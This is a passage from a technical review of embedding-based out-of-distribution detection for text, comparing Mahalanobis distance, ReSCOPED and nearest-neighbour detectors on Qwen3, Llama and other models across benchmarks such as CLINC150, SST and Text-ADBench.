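where $\nu$ is the group's mean and $C$ its covariance matrix. The left-hand part grows as the group's mean moves away from the reference mean, and the right-hand part grows with the group's spread. A tightly packed OOD group can therefore have smaller distances than widely scattered familiar texts. Saghir observed this for hateful tweets in Qwen3-0.6B. A linear classifier told them from ordinary tweets with an AUROC of 0.644, while distance computed from the same features scored 0.444. MedMCQA covers 21 medical subjects, so questions on anatomy alone may well form a tighter group.

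It isn't clear whether the LoRA matrices themselves explain the better results. The LoRA embedding combines all 32 layers, while the alternative uses only the last. LoRA also starts with random values in $A$, so even an untrained $A$ would give a compressed representation of every layer. Salimbeni and colleagues report no tests with untrained matrices, or with the frozen model's embeddings, which would show whether fine-tuning caused the last layer's failure. Subtracting the distance to a background set of other medical questions also corrected much of that failure, raising the last layer's AUROC on anatomy from 0.312 to 0.730.

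Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) followed this up with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in *LoRA-BAM*. They group the LoRA embeddings of the training questions into clusters, draw a box around each cluster, and reject any question outside all the boxes. They also add a loss that pulls each question towards a paraphrase of itself. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar questions, the boxes rejected 55% of anatomy questions and 91% of nutrition questions, compared with 25% and 35% for Mahalanobis distance. On law questions, the boxes rejected 95% and Mahalanobis distance 96%.

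The paraphrase loss barely helped Mahalanobis distance on the near-OOD subjects, but without this loss the boxes lost their advantage on anatomy. Each subject had 100 questions, so a rejection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This error is too small to explain the gaps on anatomy and nutrition, but Wu and colleagues used few random seeds and one small model.

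## Qwen3 without labels: a 2026 test

Fine-tuning on intent labels made LLaMA-7B about as good at detecting unseen banking and travel queries as the frozen 65B model. In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues reported that newer models can do well without intent labels or so many parameters. They tested frozen Qwen3, Alibaba's family of decoder-only models, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Every size beat the best BERT detector in their comparison at recognising CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. But with film reviews as the reference set and other datasets as OOD text, every size did worse than plain frozen BERT. The comparison also leaves out encoders trained with intent labels, which do much better than Qwen3 on CLINC150.

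### The label-free setting

Barkley and colleagues fit both of their detectors on unlabelled reference texts because users' prompts seldom come with labels. They leave the language model frozen because a developer who fine-tunes a model for detection has to maintain it alongside the one that answers users.

For CLINC150, the reference set is the 15,000 in-scope training queries without their intents, and the test set has 4,500 new in-scope queries and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. The other reference set is SST, the collection of film-review sentences behind SST-2. Its OOD texts are 500 each from 20 Newsgroups, Multi30K, RTE and SNLI, another set of sentence pairs. (The Qwen3 checkpoints are the versions that Alibaba had already tuned for conversation, not the raw pretrained ones.)

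The embedding of a text is the mean of its tokens' hidden states. For Qwen3-4B these come from the second-to-last layer and have 2,560 coordinates.

The first detector fits a single Gaussian to all the reference embeddings and uses the label-free Mahalanobis distance. Barkley and colleagues add 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. Their 15,000 queries amount to almost six for each coordinate of a Qwen3-4B embedding, whereas the LLaMA tests had about 150 queries for at least 4,096 coordinates.

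*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* shows how much the number of queries used to estimate the covariance matrix can matter. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on five queries per intent from ROSTD, had an AUROC of 0.850 when the matrix was estimated from those 60 queries and 0.989 when it was estimated from 30,000. Most of the gain came with the first 400 queries, so a shortage of reference texts is unlikely to explain Qwen3's results on CLINC150.

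### ReSCOPED

Mahalanobis distance is lowest, marking a text as most familiar, when the text's embedding is exactly at the mean of the reference set. In a space with many coordinates, real texts are hardly ever there. For example, a standard Gaussian with 100 coordinates has its highest density at the mean, but the squared distance of a random point from the mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of only about 14. Nearly all points are therefore in a thin shell around the mean, and statisticians call this shell the typical set. The second detector, ReSCOPED, measures whether an embedding is typical in this sense.

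ReSCOPED starts from a small diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise that has been added to the reference embeddings. To do this well, the network has to learn which way the embeddings become more probable. In statistics, the vector that points in this direction is called the score, $s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, and its length is the steepness of the log-density at $z$. (This has nothing to do with a distance score.) Barkley and colleagues then compute

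$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z,\sigma)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z s(z,\sigma)\big)$$

The numerator is the squared steepness. The denominator $\kappa$ is the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes, summed over all coordinates, and is large where the density has a sharp peak. The two have the same average over the distribution, so $T$ should be near 1 for typical points when the distribution is simple. For the standard Gaussian, $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa = d$, the number of coordinates, so $T = \lVert z\rVert^2/d$. With 100 coordinates, most points have $T$ between about 0.7 and 1.3. A point at the mean has $T = 0$, and a point 1.5 times as far from the mean as usual has $T = 2.25$.

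Real embeddings are not standard Gaussian, so their typical $T$ may differ from the Gaussian value. The detector therefore computes $T$ for every reference text, smooths these values into a density curve $q$, and uses $-\log q(T(z))$ as its distance score. A text can be unfamiliar because its $T$ is either too low or too high.

$\sigma$ is the amount of noise at which the network evaluates the density. When it is low, small irregularities in the embeddings affect the result, and when it is high, the useful structure disappears too. Barkley and colleagues used two image datasets to choose a $\sigma$ of about 0.09 and kept it for text. When they varied $\sigma$ across 59 combinations of model and task, a broad middle range worked best for both images and text, though only eight of the combinations involved text.

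Computing the curvature exactly would be slow because it needs one derivative for each of the 2,560 coordinates. ReSCOPED instead estimates it by drawing a random vector $v$ and computing $-v^\top(\nabla_z s)\,v$, whose average over many draws is $\kappa$. It uses one draw per text, which makes the score slightly random. The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one GPU.

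The two detectors are less different than they look. If the reference embeddings formed a single Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the curvature would be the same everywhere and

$$T(z) \propto (z-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-2}(z-\mu)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is Mahalanobis distance with the inverse matrix applied twice, so directions in which the reference texts hardly vary count for even more, up to a limit set by the noise. ReSCOPED can gain a real advantage only if the cloud has a more complicated shape, such as separate clusters, or if OOD texts fall inside the shell.

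### Results on CLINC150 and SST

The table gives AUROC for the frozen models with both detectors.

| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

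On CLINC150, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rises with each increase in model size, by 0.011 and then by 0.036, and the last increase brings the largest gain, as it did with LLaMA. The standard error of each figure is about 0.007, so the second gain is clearly real and the first is less certain. On SST, AUROC hardly depends on size, and the largest model is 0.014 below frozen BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

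Barkley and colleagues compare these results with adapted BERT models from *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. The best of these models had two extra rounds of training without intent labels, one on filling in missing words in the reference texts and one on telling reference texts from sentences taken from books and Wikipedia. The detector then measured a Mahalanobis distance in each of BERT's 12 layers and combined the distances. It scored 0.821 on CLINC150 and 0.981 on SST. Qwen3-4B with Mahalanobis distance scored 0.082 higher on CLINC150 and 0.030 lower on SST.

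Barkley and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that strong frozen language models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. The conclusion does not hold on SST, where even frozen BERT beats every Qwen3 model, and none of the language baselines in the comparison used class labels.

Qwen3 also looks stronger against BERT than it would against RoBERTa. In the same 2021 paper, adapted RoBERTa-base reached 0.844 on CLINC150, which reduces Qwen3-4B's lead there to 0.059. On the film reviews in SST, RoBERTa-base reached 0.999 when adapted and 0.998 when frozen. Qwen3-4B scored lower than both, although it is about 32 times larger than RoBERTa-base, which dates from 2019.

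The detectors differ as well. On frozen BERT, the single distance scores 0.024 higher than the 12 combined distances on CLINC150 and 0.032 higher on SST. Adapted BERT might therefore also do better with the single distance, but nobody has reported that test.

The detection accuracies that Barkley and colleagues list should not be compared across methods. Of the 5,500 CLINC150 test queries, 4,500 are in scope, so accepting every query would be right 81.8% of the time, and plain accuracy at the best threshold can't be lower than that. The figures from the 2021 paper are lower, at 71.1% for frozen BERT and 75.6% for the best adapted version, so they probably give the in-scope and out-of-scope groups equal weight. The new figure for frozen BERT, 82.8%, looks like plain accuracy. Comparing it with the 75.6% makes frozen BERT seem seven points better than adapted BERT, although the adapted model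 has the higher AUROC.

### Does the choice of detector stop mattering?

Barkley and colleagues mainly argue that the choice of detector matters less with a better model. For language, the evidence comes almost entirely from SST, where Mahalanobis distance leads ReSCOPED by 0.175 at 0.6B, 0.058 at 1.7B and 0.002 at 4B. Nearly all of that narrowing came from improvement in ReSCOPED. On CLINC150, the two detectors are within 0.006 of each other at every size of Qwen3, so there was no gap to narrow.

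The image results add some support, since the average gap on the harder tests fell from 0.093 to 0.005 as the vision model DINOv3 grew. This pattern may not extend to other model families. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) found that the performance of Mahalanobis distance on images varies widely with a model's pretraining data and fine-tuning.

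The two detectors could also flag different texts despite equal AUROCs. If they make different mistakes, combining them would improve detection, and the choice between them would matter for individual queries. For Qwen3 users, Mahalanobis distance is still the more practical choice, because it matches or beats ReSCOPED in all six comparisons and needs no second network.

### Pooling and the weak result on film reviews

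LLaMA-7B reached 0.991 with SST-2 as the reference set, compared with 0.951 for Qwen3-4B, even though Liu and colleagues had only 872 reference sentences. The two tests share three of their OOD datasets. LLaMA-7B is larger, which may explain part of the difference, but Liu and colleagues also used the last token's hidden state instead of the mean. Running Qwen3 with both kinds of pooling, which requires no training, would show whether the choice of pooling matters.

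Averaging a text's token embeddings discards how the tokens differ from one another. Two tokens with the values 3 and −3 in some coordinate have the same mean as two tokens with the value 0. To address this, *AP-OOD* (2026) proposes attention pooling, which gives tokens different weights, and tests it on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, with the model's own pretraining corpus as the reference set. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.678 over five kinds of OOD text and ranked posts from the forum 4chan backwards, at 0.353. Attention pooling averaged 0.867 and scored 0.880 on the 4chan posts.

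Even without learned weights, the last token often works better than the mean, though not always. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, compared the two on 12 text collections, averaging AUROC over ten detection methods. The last token did better on nine of the 12 with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but on only five with Llama 2 7B. In detecting spam text messages with Llama 3, the two differed by 18 points (90.9 against 72.4). These models had been further trained to fill in masked words before the comparison, so the results may not carry over to models without that training, such as Qwen3.

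### Encoders trained with intent labels

Podolskiy and colleagues provided the missing baseline for CLINC150 in 2021, when they fine-tuned encoders to classify the intents. Their training and test sets are the same size as those used for Qwen3. Barkley and colleagues load a version of CLINC150 with extra out-of-scope training queries but don't use them, so the scores can be compared directly.

The next table adds AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are out of scope, and recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the detector flags. Flagging at random would give an AUPR of about 0.18, because 18% of the test queries are out of scope.

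| Detector on CLINC150 | Labelled queries | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, adapted without labels | 0 | 0.821 | 0.476 |
| RoBERTa-base, adapted without labels | 0 | 0.844 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0.903 | 0.683 |
| Bag-of-words classifier, MSP | 15,000 | 0.915 | 0.667 |
| RoBERTa-base, five queries per intent, Mahalanobis | 750 | 0.948 | 0.814 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 15,000 | 0.973 | 0.886 |
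| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 15,000 | 0.984 | 0.945 |

Qwen3-4B does about as well as the bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a query and has no pretraining. That classifier is trained on the labels, however, and even BERT-base does far better than either when fine-tuned on them. Replacing frozen BERT with Qwen3-4B raises AUROC by 0.112, while fine-tuning BERT on the labels raises it by 0.182. The difference is clearer in AUPR, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.903 still raises many false alarms for each out-of-scope query it catches.

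A developer doesn't need 15,000 labels to overtake Qwen3-4B. The row with 750 labelled queries comes from *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, which appears to use the same test split. It averages 20 random choices of the training queries. Because the 750 queries are fewer than RoBERTa-base's 768 coordinates, the detector mixes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

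$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = 0.9\,\Sigma + 0.1\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

The second term adds variance to every direction in proportion to the average variance over all $d$ coordinates. This correction hardly matters on CLINC150, because the uncorrected version scored 0.943. Even the same classifier's maximum softmax probability scored 0.941, so the advantage over Qwen3 comes from the labels rather than from a sophisticated detector.

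The labels seem to help mainly by changing the embeddings, since Podolskiy and colleagues' label-free distance did almost as well after fine-tuning. Class means might still improve detection in a frozen model. Barkley and colleagues could have checked this on Qwen3 with CLINC150's labels, but they report only the label-free distance.

### Other frozen models

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect of size in Qwen2.5, the previous generation. They tested versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on film reviews, banking intents and newsgroup posts, and AUROC generally rose with size. They chose the layer by its AUROC on development data, which requires OOD examples, so their method is not label-free in the same sense. The best layer was at about the same relative depth in all three models, so a developer might be able to find that depth on a small model and use it for a larger one.

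Larger commercial embedding models are less certain to do better. Xiao and Fan found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a higher average AUROC than text-embedding-3-small on eight of their 12 collections. The large model's biggest lead was 7.5 points, on spam, but it was 3.8 points behind at spotting for-sale posts among the other topics of 20 Newsgroups.

Size can also matter less than what a model was trained to do. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* screens queries with a frozen 22-million-parameter encoder trained to compare sentences. It draws boundaries around two clusters per intent and rejects any query outside all of them. With half of CLINC150's intents known, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for out-of-scope queries was 92.0. The score fell to 78.7 when the embeddings came from SmolLM-135M, a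 decoder-only model six times larger. Neither figure is comparable with the AUROCs for Qwen3, because the method uses intent labels, sets the width of its boundaries with some out-of-scope queries, and has its own split of the data.

### The cost of screening a prompt

Before a language model generates a reply, it processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which already produces the hidden states a detector needs. The detector can average them, compute its score and stop the model before it generates a word. Barkley and colleagues measured that ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds with Qwen3-4B on one Nvidia 4090, a consumer graphics card. They give no time for Mahalanobis distance, but it should be faster, since it needs little more than one multiplication by a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix.

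They also tried scoring incomplete queries by averaging the hidden states up to each token. In their two examples, the in-scope query's score drops below the threshold as more words arrive, and the out-of-scope query's score stays above it most of the time. Scores for the first few tokens are unstable, partly because the detector was trained on complete queries. Two examples are too few to estimate how often a decision made on an incomplete query would be wrong.

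At the threshold in the illustration, the detector would probably let most out-of-scope queries through, which is a bigger obstacle to using it as a gatekeeper than its speed. The threshold accepts 99% of in-scope queries, which is sensible for a bank that doesn't want to turn customers away. Barkley and colleagues don't report how many out-of-scope queries it would catch. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.900 would catch about 30% of them. The true figure could be higher or lower.

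A company that already runs Qwen3-4B and has no labels can catch that share with almost no extra computation. One that can label five queries for each intent would do better to fine-tune RoBERTa-base and run it before the larger model. RoBERTa-base is about a thirtieth of the size, so it would add little computation per query, though new intents would require retraining.

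## Instruction tuning and contrastive training

The Qwen3 models that Barkley and colleagues tested had already gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests in a conversation, while Liu and colleagues' LLaMA models had not. It is unknown how much this difference matters, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of OOD detection between a base model and its instruction-tuned version using the same layer, pooling rule and reference set. There is much more evidence on contrastive training, which usually improves detection when it uses pairs of related texts. Even then, distance scores rarely pick out negative film reviews among positive ones.

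### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It adapts OOD scores to find wrong answers, and on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the adapted scores beat perplexity, which had an AUROC of 0.591. This shows that the scores work on a base model, but for detecting wrong answers rather than unfamiliar text.

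*Whether, Not Which* (2026) compared the hidden states of emotional texts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It used the silhouette, a number between −1 and 1 that is higher when texts are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Tuning raised the silhouette from 0.044 to 0.091 when texts were grouped by emotion, but lowered it from 0.117 to 0.066 when they were grouped by the test set they came from. If bank queries behaved the same way, the tuned model would be better at detecting unseen intents and worse at detecting text from other datasets, much like RoBERTa after fine-tuning. In Gemma 9B, however, tuning lowered the emotion silhouette from 0.089 to 0.038. All these values are low, so the groups overlap heavily in every version.

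The effect of tuning may also depend on who wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) grouped tokens by quantities such as entropy, averaged the hidden states in each group, and compared the directions of these averages in a base model and its tuned version. The cosines between the two models' directions were between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities on text the tuned model had not written, but negative for all eight on its own replies. A detector that screens users' messages runs on text the model didn't write, where tuning seems to change these directions less.

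Even a large change in the hidden states need not affect detection. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) ran 100 pairs of medical questions and answers through Qwen2.5-32B and its tuned versions, and compared the last token's hidden states layer by layer. The same method could measure how far tuning moves the embeddings of bank queries. But suppose tuning multiplied every embedding by the same invertible matrix $B$ and added the same vector. The covariance matrix would become $B\Sigma B^\top$, and the Mahalanobis distance would be

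$$(h-\mu)^\top B^\top (B\Sigma B^\top)^{-1} B\,(h-\mu) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

This is the same as before tuning, however low the cosine between the old and new embeddings. Cosine and nearest-neighbour distances would usually change.

Instruction tuning probably preserves most of the useful information. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that it adapts a model's representations of facts without changing where the model stores them. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, used LoRA to train base, instruction-tuned and "thinking" versions of Qwen3 to answer closed questions about a text, such as whether a reviewer wants a refund. All three versions were equally accurate. However, the LoRA training could have rearranged the embeddings of any version, so their equal accuracy is weak evidence about distances in a frozen model.

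### Weights, chat template and instruction

A careless comparison of a base model with a chat model would change three things at once: the weights, the chat template and the instruction. Developers usually wrap a chat model's input in a chat template, a set of markers that show whose turn it is, and often add an instruction. Both change only the input, so an experimenter can use them with either model.

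The template affects the embedding that each pooling rule produces. In Rastogi's Qwen3 prompts, the user's text is followed by markers that open the assistant's turn. If the input ends there, the last token is the same for every text, and its hidden state differs between texts only through attention to earlier tokens. With mean pooling, the template tokens before the text contribute the same hidden states every time, because a decoder-only model computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it. If 20 template tokens precede a ten-token query, two thirds of the averaged hidden states are the same for every such query, and differences between queries are a third as large as they would be if only the query's tokens were averaged. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with instructions by leaving their tokens out of the average.

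An instruction can change what the last token encodes. *ReverseEOL* (2026) describes how a prompt that asks for the text's meaning in one word makes use of the last token's bias towards next-token prediction, since the next token should then be a summary. An instruction placed before the text, such as "Decide whether this review is positive", can make the last token encode a judgement as well as a topic. The model computes the probabilities of its next token from the last hidden state, so when the next token should be an answer, that hidden state has to contain it. Nimble, one of the designs that Rastogi reimplemented, relies on this. It labels the possible answers A, B, C and so on, and scores each by the dot product of the last hidden state with the model's output vector for that letter.

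Instructions can have large effects without any change to the model's weights. In *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), adding an instruction to Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised the correlation between its word similarities and a standard set of similarity ratings from 0.286 to 0.567. Single words give a model little context, so longer texts may benefit less. But on the two datasets in *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), instructions that moved the embeddings farther tended to give worse results. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) inserts learned vectors between the instruction and the text, so contrastive training can change the model's embeddings while its weights stay frozen.

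For OOD detection, an instruction also brings in the designer's knowledge of which differences matter. "Decide whether this is about banking" should help against sports questions, but may do nothing for a banking query with an unseen intent. (kNNGuard, one of the guardrails that *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes as searching for nearest neighbours among hidden states, also uses an instruction.)

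An experiment could separate the three causes by running the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B on plain text, text in the chat template, and text in the template with an instruction. Comparing the two versions on plain text would isolate the effect of the weights, and comparing inputs within one version would isolate the effect of the template or the instruction. Barkley and colleagues' CLINC150 and film-review tests would cover both near-OOD and far-OOD text. The experiment should use both Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, because a change in only the nearest-neighbour results would mean that tuning had mostly stretched or rotated the embeddings. It should also include a second model family, because Llama and Gemma changed in opposite directions. For CLINC150, the six conditions would require about 123,000 passes over short queries and no training of the language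 model.

### Turning a chat model into an encoder

Text-ADBench, a 2025 benchmark by Xiao and Fan that they revised in August 2026, uses open large language models that started as Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. BehnamGhader and colleagues had already converted all three with LLM2Vec, a recipe that turns a decoder-only model into an encoder. The benchmark includes neither the base versions nor the chat models as released, so it does not test the effect of instruction tuning.

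LLM2Vec first lets every token attend to the tokens before and after it. Without further training, this usually makes the embeddings worse. Across 56 text-embedding datasets, it lowered Llama 3's average score from 44.0 to 30.6, though it raised Mistral's from 42.5 to 46.9.

The model then learns to use the new connections by filling in masked words. It predicts each masked token from the hidden state one position earlier, to stay close to the original pretraining. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on Wikipedia text for 1,000 steps, which took about 100 minutes for a 7B model.

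Contrastive training comes last. The unsupervised version, from *SimCSE* (2021), passes each sentence through the model twice with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, so the two embeddings differ slightly. The loss has the same form as the contrastive loss that Uppaal and colleagues used on RoBERTa, except that a sentence's only match is its own second embedding. *SimCSE* argues that the loss also evens out how much the embeddings vary in different directions, which should help scores such as nearest-neighbour distance that don't correct for uneven variation. Supervised contrastive training replaces the second copy of the sentence with a different but related text. These pairs provide the supervision, so the training uses no labels from the anomaly-detection tasks.

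### Contrastive training on 12 tasks

Xiao and Fan built 12 tasks from eight datasets. In each task, the reference set contains only normal texts, and the test set also contains anomalies. In one task, psychology abstracts are normal and abstracts from six other fields are anomalous. Five tasks use DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, and each treats one category as normal and four others as anomalous.

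They made 33 embeddings of every text. Twenty-seven came from the three chat models, each in three LLM2Vec versions with three pooling rules per version. The other six came from three OpenAI models, BERT with two pooling rules, and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. They ran ten detectors on each embedding.

The next table shows AUROC, in percent, averaged over all 12 tasks and ten detectors. On the same measure, BERT with mean pooling scores 67.7 and GloVe scores 66.1.

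| Model and pooling | Masked-word training only | With unsupervised contrastive training | With supervised contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, last token | 60.7 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 2, mean | 62.7 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3, last token | 75.6 | 68.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3, mean | 71.1 | 71.3 | 80.8 |
| Mistral, last token | 76.2 | 76.3 | 79.3 |
| Mistral, mean | 71.4 | 69.1 | 76.3 |

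Supervised contrastive training raises the average in every row by 3 to 20 points. Unsupervised contrastive training raises it meaningfully only for Llama 2, and lowers it by seven points for Llama 3 with last-token pooling.

Unsupervised contrastive training helps Llama 2 much more than Llama 3 or Mistral on Reuters news stories, where the normal stories are about company earnings and acquisitions and the anomalies are about anything else. With mean pooling, it raises Llama 2's AUROC from 61.2 to 86.7, and the supervised version raises it to 89.8, while BERT scores 80.3. The unsupervised version adds only 1.4 points for Llama 3 and 3.8 for Mistral.

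Llama 2 may have gained so much from contrastive training partly because it started low, with embeddings that scored below GloVe's. On BehnamGhader and colleagues' 56 datasets, adding attention in both directions and masked-word training improved Llama 2 by only 1.2 points over the original chat model, compared with 7.0 for Mistral. Text-ADBench leaves out the original chat models, so it can't show whether these changes had made Llama 2 worse at detecting anomalies.

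Contrastive training probably helps more by rearranging information than by adding it. Rastogi also tried versions of Qwen3 further trained for embedding or reranking. After he trained them to answer questions, they were no more accurate than the ordinary versions on familiar sources and up to 2.1 points less accurate on new ones. A distance detector has no such training stage, so it depends much more on how the embeddings are already arranged.

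Contrastive training can improve the arrangement of embeddings for one task and worsen it for another. In the 20 Newsgroups task, the anomalies are posts offering things for sale, and the other 19 topics are normal. Mistral with last-token pooling scores 72.0 before contrastive training, 56.9 after the unsupervised version and 53.1 after the supervised one. With nearest-neighbour distance alone, the scores are 72.4, 47.6 and 52.0.

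One possible reason is that a post selling a graphics card shares its subject with posts in the computer hardware groups. Contrastive training may bring their embeddings closer together and weaken the signs that the first is an advertisement. But Llama 2 improves on the same task, from 47.4 to 59.3 and 57.5, so the effect also depends on the model.

### Last token or mean

Last-token pooling gives the higher average in six of the nine pairs in the table. The advantage can be large on individual tasks. On psychology abstracts, for example, supervised Llama 2 scores 67.2 with last-token pooling and 50.0 with mean pooling. However, BehnamGhader and colleagues found that LLM2Vec worked best with mean pooling on a selection of 15 text-embedding datasets.

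This disagreement is hard to explain. The unsupervised contrastive training used mean pooling, which ought to favour the mean, and attention in both directions lets every token draw on the whole text. The last token may still partly serve its original role of holding what the model needs to continue the text. Most of the decoder-based embedding models surveyed in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) also use the last token, but their developers usually train them to do so.

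The Enron email results for supervised Llama 3 can't help settle the question, because seven of the ten detectors have exactly the same score under all three pooling rules, which looks like a copying error.

### Simple and deep detectors

Seven of the ten detectors are simple methods, and three train a neural network on the reference embeddings. Xiao and Fan conclude that the neural networks have no advantage. When they take the best embedding for each task, the distance to the third-nearest neighbour averages 90.7. The best of the neural networks, an autoencoder, averages 89.5. (It learns to compress and reconstruct the reference embeddings, and texts that it reconstructs badly count as anomalies.)

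Those figures are optimistic for both methods, because choosing the best embedding for each task requires labelled anomalies. Averaged over all 33 embeddings, the autoencoder scores 78.9 and nearest-neighbour distance 77.7. The results probably understate how well DPAD, another of the neural networks, can perform. It scores exactly 50.0 on most tasks with OpenAI's embeddings, which suggests that it failed to run properly.

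Mahalanobis distance is not among the ten. The most similar method in the benchmark uses principal component analysis. It ignores the directions in which the reference embeddings vary most and measures how far a text lies from the mean along the remaining ones. It averages only 71.7, although Kamoi and Kobayashi found the low-variance directions the most useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

The choice of detector can matter more than these averages show. For psychology abstracts with mean-pooled embeddings from unsupervised Mistral, nearest-neighbour distance scores 39.9, which is worse than guessing. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely texts are packed around a given text and around its neighbours, scores 66.9. Psychology abstracts may be more spread out than the others, which would often put a normal abstract farther from its neighbours than an anomalous one.

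Xiao and Fan also propose a shortcut for choosing a combination of embedding and detector. They hid half the results for a task and predicted the missing AUROCs with a model that gives each embedding and each detector one number and multiplies the two. The average error was between 2.5% and 7%, but small errors are easy to achieve here because most results within a task are similar. The error is smallest on the IMDB film reviews, where nearly every AUROC is close to 50.

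### Negative film reviews

In the IMDB task, positive reviews count as normal and negative ones as anomalous. Each of the 33 embeddings has an average score between 43.7 and 56.5 across the ten detectors. Using contrastive training, a larger model or a commercial embedding does not raise this average far above chance.

Negative reviews are hard to distinguish from positive ones by embedding distance because they differ in little besides their verdict. Both discuss plots and actors in similar language and at similar length. The distance adds up differences over all directions, so differences in the other directions can obscure a clear difference in one.

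Suppose the embeddings of positive reviews follow a standard Gaussian distribution with 100 coordinates, and those of negative reviews follow the same distribution shifted by two standard deviations along one coordinate. A classifier that used only that coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.92. The squared distance from the positive reviews' mean would average 100 for positive reviews and 104 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of about 14 in both groups. Classifying by that distance would give an AUROC of only about 0.58, or 0.51 with 4,096 coordinates.

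Nearest-neighbour distance does better than the average detector on IMDB, reaching 70.0 with supervised Llama 2 and mean pooling, and 73.4 with OpenAI's largest embedding model. Some of this advantage may come from recognising films rather than sentiment. Many films have several reviews in the collection, and a review of a widely disliked film will have few positive reviews of the same film near it.

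The SST-2 results are more suspect. With supervised Mistral, nearest-neighbour distance scores 75.3 using the last token and 79.5 using the mean. Xiao and Fan describe the source of SST-2 as 11,855 sentences, but their task contains 68,078 texts, so most of these must be phrases cut from the sentences. A positive test phrase can therefore share most of its words with a positive phrase in the reference set.

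In a smaller experiment with 1,000 reference texts instead of 10,000, the same method scored only 53.7 on SST-2. On Reuters and on spam text messages, it stayed within about a point of the full last-token results. The drop on SST-2 would fit with shared wording having raised the earlier score. But scores also fell on several other tasks, including psychology abstracts and two of the DBpedia tasks, so the smaller reference set may have lowered scores in other ways.

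Xiao and Fan also tested prompting in the smaller experiment. They gave the instruction-tuned Mistral 100 normal texts and asked it to rate how abnormal each new text was, from 0 to 1. The prompt listed possible differences such as topic, style and meaning, but did not mention sentiment. Mistral scored 73.1 on IMDB and 82.1 on SST-2, compared with 54.7 and 53.7 for nearest-neighbour distance. Llama 3 scored 80.9 on SST-2 but exactly 50.0 on IMDB, the score it would get by giving every review the same rating.

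On most other tasks, prompting was much worse. Across all 12 tasks, it averaged 55.9 with Mistral and 54.6 with Llama 3, while the embedding methods averaged between 76.8 and 81.1. Mistral can evidently detect a change in sentiment that a distance between its embeddings misses. Adding an instruction to judge sentiment, then computing a distance score from the last token's embedding, might make the difference large enough to detect, but Xiao and Fan report no such test.

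## Text length as a hidden cause of high scores

Embedding distance mostly fails to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, but it separates film-review sentences from newsgroup posts almost perfectly. The posts are also much longer than the sentences, so a detector could tell them apart by length alone. Nobody appears to have tested this on the standard pairs of datasets. On other texts, Saghir (2026) found that several high-scoring detectors did little better than guessing once familiar and unfamiliar texts had similar lengths.

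Length inflates AUROC only when the score depends on length and the two groups differ in length. If a bank's in-scope and out-of-scope queries are equally long, a score that rises with length will be somewhat noisier but won't favour either group.

### How length enters an embedding

In a decoder-only model, the last token gathers information from the rest of the text through attention, which computes a weighted average of one vector per token:

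$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{T}\alpha_j v_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T}\alpha_j = 1$$

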